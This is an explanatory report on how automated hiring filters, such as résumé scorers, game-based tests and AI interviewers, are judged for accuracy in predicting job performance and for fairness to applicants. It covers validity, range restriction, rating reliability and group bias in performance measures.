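# Judging automated hiring filters: accuracy in predicting job performance and fairness to applicants

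## Automated screening and the two standards for judging it

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank, reject or interview job applicants before a person decides whom to hire. It is one kind of filter, meaning any step in hiring that lets some applicants through and stops others. Having a recruiter skim résumés is another. Employers use software largely because they receive so many applications. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues describe one advertisement for a junior programmer that drew 34,493 applications.

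People who judge automated hiring filters disagree about what makes one better than another. One standard is accuracy in predicting job performance. The other is fairness to applicants, both as members of groups and as individuals. Filters can rank differently on the two standards.

### From application to hire

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide hiring into five stages: job design, where a manager sets out what the job involves; sourcing, where recruiters advertise it or approach people directly; screening, where they check applications against the requirements; interviewing; and offering. Software can affect hiring well before the screening stage. Most of the 22 US recruiters they interviewed in late 2025 said they made the final decisions themselves, yet many used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to define job qualifications or write the rubrics for grading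 interviews. A qualification that a chatbot adds to the advertisement affects who passes screening, even if people do all the screening by hand.

Most automated screening takes place between the application and the final interview. Résumé scoring is the most commonly studied form. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software first parses the résumé and the job description, extracting structured information from free text. It then turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a program can compare them. Next it scores how closely they match and ranks the scores to produce a shortlist for a recruiter to review.

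Simple systems compare weighted keywords. More recent ones use a language model to turn each text into a vector, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so "supervised staff" can match "managed a team" even though the phrases share no words. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Other systems skip the comparison and ask a large language model for a recommendation. Punzi and colleagues note that keyword systems are easier to inspect but poor at capturing meaning.

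A similarity score is not in itself a prediction of job performance, because the calculation uses no data on how anyone has performed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) explains that some vendors train their models on past hiring and performance records. Those records contain real outcomes, but they also reflect any flaws in past decisions. Amazon drew wide criticism for a résumé screener that marked applicants down when the word "women" appeared, as in "captain of women's crew team".

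Game-based tests replace the résumé with behaviour. The vendor pymetrics built 16 short online games to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records for 2018 to 2022 and describe the procedure:

1. The employer picks at least 50 of its current employees in the role, who play the games.
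2. pymetrics trains a model to tell their play apart from that of random people in its database.
3. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, and the model gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1.
4. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". The average position had 58.2% of its applicants recommended.

The filter is trained to identify applicants who resemble current staff. Whether they resemble *good* staff depends on which employees the employer picks as examples. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game scores predict performance, so their data can be used to assess fairness but not accuracy.

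Software can conduct an interview, assess it, or do both. In an asynchronous interview, applicants record answers online with no interviewer present, and an algorithm may then assess the recordings. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this practice. In the experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), which had 70,000 applicants, AI voice agents conducted some of the interviews and human recruiters evaluated all of them. The platform that Aka and colleagues studied automates both steps. Its software derives a list of skills from the job description, talks with the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions, and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. A recruiter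 reads the report and draws up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the finalists.

About 75% of the applicants that platform invited to an AI interview never completed it, so the interview requirement itself filtered out most of them before the software rated anyone.

In all of these designs a person still decides whom to hire, but applicants are sometimes rejected without a person deciding it. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions in the pymetrics data averaged 2,404 applications each, more than a recruiter could review.

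### How widely employers use it

*The State of AI in HR 2026*, published by SHRM, the US association for human resources (HR) professionals, reports that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. The figure comes from a survey of SHRM's own research panel between 5 and 23 December 2025. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in the main text but 1,722 in the note on method. The figure also covers uses such as scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, which do not filter out applicants. However, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since large employers also tend to attract the most applications, the share of *applications* handled by such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it.

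Li and colleagues cite a much higher figure, from a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. That category covers far more than AI. It includes simple rules such as dropping résumés that lack a listed requirement, which most employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases in which they store applications, can apply. An employer can also have such a system without relying on it much. Among 1,725 respondents to a survey in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 12.1% reported that applicant tracking systems handled all screening tasks and 29.5% that they were in frequent use, while 20.3% reported no use at all.

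Official statistics have better samples but do not isolate hiring. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. About 18% of firms used AI in any business function, so the 27% figure for recruiting alone seems to describe larger organisations with HR staff. Estimates also depend on who answers. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) points out that surveys of senior executives, who take a broad view of whether the firm uses any AI, produce much higher estimates than surveys of direct use.

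### Accuracy and fairness as rival standards

People who judge a filter by accuracy see its purpose as finding applicants who can do the job. A more accurate filter means fewer bad hires, and it makes ability count for more than connections or a polished résumé. Some would add that fair hiring means choosing the best-qualified person, so no separate standard of fairness is needed.

Critics of judging filters by accuracy alone answer that a filter also determines who earns a living, and that the people it judges have no say in its design. These critics disagree about how much weight fairness should get. Some treat it as a goal alongside accuracy, so that an employer may give up a little of one for more of the other. Others would use accuracy only to rank filters that are already fair.

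Li and colleagues built two résumé-screening algorithms from the records of a Fortune 500 firm. They estimated that applicants chosen for interview by either algorithm were far more likely to be hired than those chosen by the firm's own recruiters. The algorithm with the slightly higher hiring rate would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed by more than half, while the other would have more than doubled it. Someone who cares only about the hiring rate would pick the first algorithm, but someone who gives weight to representation would probably not.

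### The basic measures

The usual measure of accuracy is *validity*, the correlation between a filter's scores and a performance measure. A performance measure is a recorded proxy for doing the job well, such as a supervisor's rating, sales or length of stay. A validity of 0 means no relation, and 1 means perfect prediction. If validity is 0.3, applicants who score one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above average will perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average. Employers can usually compute validity only for the people they hired, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores. This narrower spread, called range restriction, weakens the correlation.

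The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who pass the filter:

selection rate = applicants in the group who pass ÷ all applicants in the group

If 60 of 200 women pass, their selection rate is 30%.

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Across all pymetrics applications from people who stated their race, 58.3% of those from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants passed, so the impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny.

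The *standardised difference*, written *d*, compares scores before anyone applies a pass mark:

d = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation of scores

If group A averages 75 points and group B 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. A gap of that size can have a large effect on who passes, even if it looks modest. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer sets the pass mark at group A's average, half of group A passes but only 31% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.62.

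Validity provides no information about groups, and the other three measures provide none about performance, so a filter can do well on validity and badly on the others, or the reverse. In the extreme case, a lottery has zero validity but, over many draws, selects every group at the same rate, which gives an impact ratio of 1.

### Who bears each error

A filter can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the table, everyone who passes the filter gets the job, which is a simplification.

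| | The filter lets the applicant through | The filter stops the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Would do the job well** | Good worker hired. Both sides gain, and the employer sees the result. | Good worker rejected. The applicant loses the job. The employer loses a good worker and never finds out. |
| **Would do the job badly** | Bad hire. The employer bears most of the cost and sees it. | Poor performer rejected. The employer avoids a cost, also without seeing it. |

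The right-hand column is hard to fill in. Suppose 100 people apply and the employer hires the 30 who pass, of whom 20 do well and 10 do badly. The employer can tell from its records that two thirds of its hires did well, but not how many of the 70 rejected applicants would have. If 20 of them would have done well, the filter turned away half of all the good workers who applied. If only 5 would have, it turned away one in five.

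This lack of performance data for rejected applicants is called missing outcomes, or the selective labels problem. It also gives employers more reason to reduce bad hires than wrongful rejections. An employer can see bad hires in reviews and on the payroll, so it has reason to keep adjusting a filter until they become rare. It has no such record of the good applicants the filter wrongly rejected, and the harm falls mostly on those applicants.

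### Three things "fair" can mean

People who call a filter unfair may mean different things. One complaint is that its *selection rates* are unequal, with a much smaller share of one group passing than of another. Auditors can check this easily, partly because they only have to count who applied and who passed, and don't need data on job performance. But these counts don't show whether the groups differed in anything relevant to the job.

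Another concerns what *scores and errors* amount to in each group. Here a filter is fair if the same score goes with the same average performance whoever earns it, and if good workers from one group are no more likely to be rejected than good workers from another. Equal selection rates do not guarantee either condition. Take two groups of 100 applicants and a filter that passes 30 from each, an impact ratio of 1:

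| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do the job well | 40 | 20 |
| Applicants who pass | 30 | 30 |
| Of those who pass, number who do well | 24 (80%) | 15 (50%) |
| Good workers rejected | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Passing the filter is much stronger evidence of good work for applicants in group A than for those in group B, and good workers in group A are more likely to be rejected than those in group B. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss both differences. Detecting this kind of unfairness requires performance data, including data on rejected applicants, whom nobody saw at work.

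The remaining complaint is about the treatment of the individual, which group averages cannot settle. An applicant may object that the filter relied on a factual mistake or on something irrelevant to the job, or that nobody would explain or reconsider the rejection. Some of this depends more on the procedures around the software than on its scores. For example, pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, during which the applicant could not retake the tests. Someone who played badly because of a headache carried that result to every pymetrics employer for most of a year, even if the games selected different groups at similar rates and predicted performance well on average.

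## Choosing what counts as good job performance

We can measure a hiring filter's accuracy only against recorded outcomes. The same filter can predict employees' sales well but barely predict how long they stay. Anyone judging a filter must therefore first choose an outcome, which psychologists call the criterion, to represent good job performance. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"*, an article about general and specific ability tests, argues that work psychologists often define the criterion vaguely and measure it badly.

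### What employers record

Most research measures job performance by supervisors' ratings. Employers can use other records, but each leaves out part of the job and includes things that have little to do with it.

| Performance measure | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Work the supervisor never sees | The supervisor's personal standards, friendships and prejudices |
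| Output or sales | Help given to colleagues, and often quality | Luck, and differences in territory, shifts or equipment |
| Length of stay | How well the person worked while there | Layoffs, family moves and offers from other employers |
| Promotion | Good work by people who stay in the same role | Guesses about potential, and whether a vacancy came up |
| Passing a later interview | Everything that happens on the job | Skill at interviews, and the interviewer's tastes |
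| Being hired | Everything that happens on the job | Past recruiters' mistakes and prejudices |
| Resembling current staff | Good workers unlike those the employer already has | Traits that staff share for reasons unrelated to the work |

Data on interviews, hires and resemblance to current staff are attractive because the employer doesn't have to wait months to see how anyone works, but they include nothing about the applicant's work. For instance, the hiring rates that Li and colleagues estimated for their résumé-screening algorithms show how often the firm would have approved the applicants, which may differ from how often they would have done well.

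Measures taken on the job can disagree too. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which supervisors' ratings correlated fairly weakly with objective measures of performance. Promotions can even favour a different group than ratings do. Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research by Benson, Li and Shue on 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. On average, women received higher performance ratings than men and were less likely to quit, but their managers rated their potential 8.3% lower, and they were 14% less likely to be promoted. At that firm, a filter trained to predict promotion could have learned to favour men, while one trained to predict performance ratings or retention could have learned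 to favour women.

### Reliability and the correction for it

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Reliability is the consistency of a performance measure, on a scale from 0 (all random error) to 1 (no random error). For ratings, researchers usually estimate it as the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, warn against estimating it from the consistency of one supervisor's answers to different questions. Those answers tend to agree closely even when a second supervisor would rate the employee quite differently.

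Random error in the performance measure makes a filter look less accurate than it is. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

The formula follows from treating each rating as a true value plus random error. The error is unrelated to the filter's scores, so it doesn't affect how scores and ratings vary together, but it increases the spread of the ratings. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by that spread, so the error lowers the result. If reliability is 0.60, true values account for 60% of the variance in ratings, and their standard deviation is √0.60, or 0.775, times that of the ratings. An observed correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.775, or 0.32. The correction doesn't improve the employer's choices, because the filter has not changed. The corrected figure estimates how well the filter would predict supervisors' ratings if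 they contained no random error.

The result depends on the reliability estimate used in the formula. Sackett and colleagues give averages of 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for non-managerial jobs, taken from the 2022 conference version of a meta-analysis. The published version, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), pooled 132 samples and raised the averages to 0.57 and 0.68. For a manager's job, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.37 with the earlier estimate and 0.33 with the later one. The published version advises against using a single average for all jobs and recommends an estimate specific to the type of job or to the employer's own ratings.

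The reliability of ratings also varies with their purpose. In a separate meta-analysis, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) estimated a reliability of 0.61 for ratings that supervisors gave for research and 0.45 for those they gave for administrative purposes. An employer that tests a filter against its ordinary appraisals is probably using the less reliable kind. A lower reliability produces a larger upward correction to the filter's estimated accuracy, so anyone selling a filter has an incentive to quote a low one. Sackett and colleagues point out that the higher of two credible reliability estimates is the cautious choice.

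Output has random error too, since anyone can have a bad week. Sackett and colleagues describe a study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items processed per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four weeks combined. In the figures Salgado and Moscoso collected for workers not paid by the piece, reliability rose from 0.55 over one week to 0.97 over 30 weeks. Recording output for longer removes most of its random error but still misses the parts of the job that output doesn't cover.

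The correction cannot remove errors that supervisors share. If every supervisor favours likeable employees, their ratings will agree and reliability will be high. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, note that likability can raise both interview scores and performance ratings. This raises the correlation between the two without making the interview better at identifying good work.

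### Which part of the job to predict

Researchers often divide job performance into *task performance* (carrying out the core duties), *citizenship* (such as helping colleagues) and *counterproductive behaviour* (misconduct). Overall ratings may mix all three. Sackett and colleagues complain that validity studies often don't say what supervisors were told to include in their ratings.

The best predictor of one part of job performance can be useless for another. Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, found that such ability correlated 0.23 with citizenship and −0.02 with misconduct. Ability mattered far more than personality traits for task performance but far less for misconduct. An employer worried about theft and one worried about slow or inaccurate work could therefore reasonably prefer different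 tests.

According to a summary of the same research in The Psychologist, people with higher ability admit to as much bad behaviour as anyone else, but supervisors and others notice less of it. A filter trained on supervisors' reports of misconduct might therefore partly select people who are good at not getting caught.

A constructed example shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose an employer is comparing two filters:

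| | Correlation with task performance | Correlation with good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Filter B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The employer puts both parts of performance on the same scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Each filter's correlation with the total is then proportional to:

(weight on tasks × correlation with tasks) + (weight on conduct × correlation with conduct)

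If task performance and conduct each have a weight of 1, filter A scores 0.40 and filter B scores 0.50, so B is more accurate. If the weight on task performance is raised to 3, A scores 1.20 and B scores 0.90, so A is more accurate. A is more accurate whenever the weight on task performance is more than 1.5 times the weight on conduct. The right weights depend on what the employer wants from the job, so data on the filters can't determine them.

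Some researchers object to adding up such different measures at all. *Can a general factor be derived from employees' responses to items*, a study of how to measure work performance, agrees with them but notes that there is no widely recognised procedure for assessing a filter's fairness and usefulness against several measures at once. In practice, most people who build a statistical filter pick one measure.

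How well a test predicts performance can depend on what counts as good performance. Hough and Oswald cite research on medical schools that used a situational judgement test, in which applicants say how they would handle a described situation. The test, which covered dealing with people, predicted performance in schools that emphasised patient care but not in those that emphasised basic science. Sackett and colleagues report that the measured validity of ability tests averaged 0.31 in older studies and 0.23 in studies conducted this century. One suggested reason for the decline is that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing jobs, where performance meant the quantity and quality of output, whereas recent ones give more weight to teamwork.

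Employers also have to choose between *typical performance*, a person's average over a long period, and *maximum performance*, the best the person can do when trying hard. In research for the US Army in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people make an effort for a short time when someone is watching, so these tests measure something close to maximum performance. Performance over a year depends more on motivation. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 people search the internet for information and found that their motivation rose significantly under maximum-performance conditions.

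Sackett and colleagues therefore expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better than typical performance. Military data fit this, since ability tests predicted scores on hands-on tasks better than they predicted supervisors' ratings. An employer whose training and management get people working near their best might choose to predict maximum performance. Typical performance is probably the better target for an employer that leaves staff mostly on their own.

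### Group differences in the measures

If supervisors rate one group too low, a filter that predicts their ratings will repeat the error in hiring. US research finds racial gaps in ratings. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) pooled 97 studies and found that supervisors rated White employees 0.28 standard deviations higher than Black employees on average. The gap alone doesn't establish bias, because it could also reflect real differences in performance, whatever their cause.

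Comparing raters of different races gives better evidence of bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that White and Black raters each gave higher ratings to employees of their own race. The correlation between employees' race and their ratings was 0.183 for White raters and −0.220 for Black raters. In workplaces, such differences were more likely where Black employees were a small share of the staff. However, only 14 of the studies had data on Black raters, compared with 74 for White raters, and the comparison mixed workplace and laboratory studies.

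The usual reply to the charge of bias is that gaps also appear on measures that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.22 on objective measures, only slightly smaller than the gap in ratings. *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) reports gaps on objective measures that were about as large as those on subjective measures, or larger. For job knowledge, the gap was 0.55 on objective measures but only 0.15 when supervisors judged it.

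Other reviews disagree. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, an older meta-analysis, found a gap between White and non-White employees of 0.284 on supervisors' ratings and practically none (−0.009) on objective results. McKay and McDaniel cite another, by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, that found gaps of 0.30 on ratings and 0.12 on objective results. The reviews disagree partly because "objective" covers measures from written tests to absences, and the size of the gap varies greatly with the measure. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap was 0.53 for job knowledge tests and 0.13 for ratings of citizenship. For dismissals it was −0.30, which means employers were less likely to fire Black employees, but this estimate rests on only six samples.

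Objective measures can also be unfair. McKay and McDaniel give the example of police forces that assign Black and White officers to areas with different crime rates, which affects how much the officers can achieve. Customers can also create differences. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* reports evidence from a US restaurant chain that customers may discriminate against workers by race and gender. A gap on objective measures therefore weakens the case that supervisors' prejudice explains the whole gap in ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings are fair.

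Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, instead compared ratings with other measures of the same people's work and found a closer match for Black employees than for White ones. This counts against the idea that supervisors simply ignore what Black employees do, although it may mean that White employees' ratings depend more on things other than their work.

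In *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025) found that managers generally rated people of colour lower than White employees, but rated women, particularly White women, higher than men. Hiding employees' self-ratings from managers did not change these gaps, because managers relied on the previous year's ratings. An error can therefore persist from one year to the next, and averaging several years of ratings would not remove it.

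The design of a rating scale can matter too. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes an online platform that replaced customers' five-star ratings of workers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After the change, the researchers no longer found racial gaps in ratings or income. They suggest that a simple choice between good and bad leaves less room for subtle bias. The simpler scale also loses little information if 85% of customers were already giving five stars, as Rice Business reports in an article on the study.

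### Learning from a flawed record

A filter trained on biased ratings can predict them very well and still reject good workers. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in each would do good work. Supervisors would give good ratings to all 50 in group A but to only 30 of the 50 in group B, and would rate everyone else as poor. Compare a filter that predicts the ratings perfectly with one that predicts the work perfectly:

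| | Predicts the ratings | Predicts the work |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Group B applicants who pass | 30 | 50 |
| Applicants whose result matches their rating | 200 of 200 (100%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Applicants whose result matches their work | 180 of 200 (90%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

An employer that checked both filters against its ratings would choose the first, which turns away 20 good workers from group B. Correcting for reliability would not reveal the mistake, because if all the supervisors had the same bias, they would agree with one another and reliability would be 1.

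Past applications and hiring decisions can skew a filter in a similar way. The best-known case is the résumé screener that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, says that a team began work on the screener in 2014, aiming to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

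By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Its models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

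Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random, so it would be too generous to call it an accurate predictor of even a biased record. They blamed problems with the underlying data and did not mention any data on how well past hires had done their jobs. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a group difference from old résumés, but it provides little evidence about how a tool trained on real performance data would behave.

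Amazon edited the models to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but people familiar with the project said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

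## Estimating accuracy when only hired applicants are observed

Once an employer has chosen a performance measure, it can check a filter only against the people it hired. The correlation between scores and performance among these hires usually understates how well the filter sorts applicants. This problem, called range restriction, arises because hires' scores differ little, and small differences in scores go with only small differences in performance.

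### How selection weakens a correlation

Psychologists have a standard formula for the size of this effect. Suppose scores and performance are both on a scale where applicants average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If validity among applicants is r, then:

performance = r × score + other influences

The other influences have a variance of 1 − r², which brings the total variance of performance to 1. Now suppose the employer hires only the highest scorers, and write u for the standard deviation of their scores. Choosing people by score alone changes neither the slope r nor the other influences, so the variance of performance among hires is r²u² + 1 − r². A correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of scores, divided by the standard deviation of performance. Therefore:

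correlation among hires = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, an employer might use a test with a validity of 0.50 and hire the top 10% of applicants by score. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among hires is 0.411 times that among all applicants. The formula's numerator is then 0.50 × 0.411, or 0.206, and its denominator is √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.169), or 0.890. The correlation among hires is 0.206 ÷ 0.890, or 0.23, less than half its value among applicants.

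| Share of applicants hired | Standard deviation of hires' scores | Correlation among hires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Running the formula backwards gives the usual correction. Write R for the correlation among hires and U for the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires':

corrected correlation = R × U ÷ √(1 + R²(U² − 1))

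With R at 0.23 and U at 2.43, the result is again 0.50. The correction works only if performance rises with scores along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every score. The employer can't check this for low scores because it hired nobody who had them.

### Why a weak correlation does not show that an interview is useless

An interview that predicts performance well can still show a weak correlation with appraisals among the people hired. If a firm hires the top 10% of applicants by interview score, an interview with a validity of 0.50 would produce a correlation of only about 0.23 among hires. Random error in the appraisals would lower the expected correlation further. Even without that error, chance could easily move the figure anywhere between −0.05 and 0.48 in a sample of 50 hires. A manager at this firm who found a correlation of 0.10 among 50 hires might therefore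 be wrong to conclude that the interviews are a waste of time.

The correlation can weaken even more when an employer combines methods. Suppose an interview and a test each have a validity of 0.40 and are unrelated, and the employer adds the two scores and hires the top 10%. Among hires, the interview's correlation with performance is only 0.10. Anyone hired after a weak interview must have done very well on the test, so hires with weak interviews perform almost as well as the others.

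During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let more than 1,000 candidates start pilot training regardless of their scores on its selection tests. The combined score correlated 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the candidates who would have met the pass mark in force by the end of the war. If the Air Forces had only had data on that smaller group, it might have dropped a very good set of tests.

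A weak correlation is not evidence that an interview works, because a useless interview would also produce one. To tell a useful interview from a useless one, the employer needs to know how widely applicants' scores varied or, better, how some of the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Following applicants or testing current staff

A *predictive* study scores people when they apply and later collects performance data on those who were hired. A *concurrent* study tests people who already work for the employer and compares their scores with their current performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that they make up about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods. Their drawbacks are that staff with secure jobs may try less hard on a test than applicants do, and that they have less reason to exaggerate their virtues.

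The two designs can produce very different amounts of range restriction. If an employer used the test to choose its hires, their scores may vary much less than applicants' scores. In a concurrent study, the employer hired its staff by some other method. Test scores then vary less only to the extent that the test correlates with that earlier method, which psychologists call indirect range restriction. If c is the correlation between the test and the earlier method, and u is the standard deviation of hires' scores on the earlier method, then:

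standard deviation of hires' test scores = √(1 − c²(1 − u²))

Suppose a firm hired the top 30% of applicants by interview, which makes u 0.51 for the interview scores, and later gave those staff an ability test that correlates 0.50 with the interview. The formula gives a u of 0.90 for the test, so the spread of test scores is a tenth smaller among the staff than among all applicants. If the firm had hired the top 30% on the test itself, the spread would have been almost halved.

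To correct for range restriction, a researcher needs the spread of scores among both applicants and hires. Most studies don't report both, and concurrent studies usually can't, because they test current employees rather than applicants. Researchers therefore averaged U, the ratio of the two spreads, over the few studies that had it, almost all of them predictive, and applied the average to every study. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave concurrent studies a large correction even though range restriction had barely affected them.

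One of their examples is a 2003 meta-analysis of ability tests in Europe. It covered 120 studies and had estimates of U for 20 of them, which averaged 1.61. Correcting for range restriction and unreliable ratings raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, yet 78% of the studies had tested current staff.

About half of those 20 estimates had a further flaw. The researchers had calculated U from the share of applicants the employer hired, as if the employer had chosen people by test score alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this shortcut against data from 174 US colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. The shortcut implies a U of 1.54 for SAT admissions test scores, but the real figure was 1.2 because colleges also consider grades, essays and other factors.

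### The revised estimates

For more than 20 years, the standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It put the validity of ability tests at 0.51, based on studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The average observed correlation in those studies was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

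That last step used a U of 1.5, although the researchers had no data on applicants. Hunter had pooled staff from many different jobs and treated their spread as that of the applicants for each job. Sackett and colleagues consider a U that large implausible because none of the employers had used the test to choose the staff in the studies. They point out that 264 later studies of the same test, run in the same way, gave a U of only 1.06.

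Their rule is to correct for range restriction only with a sound estimate of it, because they consider a small underestimate of accuracy better than a large overestimate. The table gives their results for some of the main methods, with minor later updates. The last column shows the range for the middle 80% of settings, after allowing for chance variation between studies.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
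|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biodata (life-history questions, weighted by how well each predicted performance) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
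| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The range correction explains only part of the change in the interview estimates. Removing it from the old data gives 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. The rest of the change, to 0.42 and 0.19, comes from other meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues included in their average.

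The range of a method's validity across settings matters as much as its average. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but in one setting in ten their validity is below 0.18. Employers design their own interviews, and some do it badly. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer biodata, which has a slightly lower average but rarely performs that poorly. They also found that combining methods makes up for much of the drop from the old validity estimates to the new ones. Across all combinations of up to five common methods, average validity fell from 0.51 to 0.47.

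None of these figures covers games, automatically scored video interviews or résumé-scoring software. The underlying meta-analyses predate these tools, so a vendor that cites the validity of structured interviews to support an AI interviewer assumes that the two work equally well.

### The dispute over the corrections

Researchers disagree about how strongly employers had already selected their staff for whatever a test measures, though hardly anyone disputes the formulas. Most of the original studies don't record how those employers hired.

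Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that an earlier hiring method can plausibly correlate very highly with the test under study, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Either would mean more range restriction in concurrent studies than Sackett and colleagues allow for. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, explains how range restriction could occur without any formal test. Employers look for people who can reason and learn, and they judge this from education and interviews. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. Staff in any one job will therefore be more alike in ability than the general population.

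Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such strong restriction can occur but is unlikely to be typical of the studies in meta-analyses. They favour correcting whenever the necessary information is available. Their earlier calculations suggest that the effect becomes sizeable only when the test correlates at about 0.70 or more with the earlier method and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. Different kinds of hiring method rarely correlate above 0.50.

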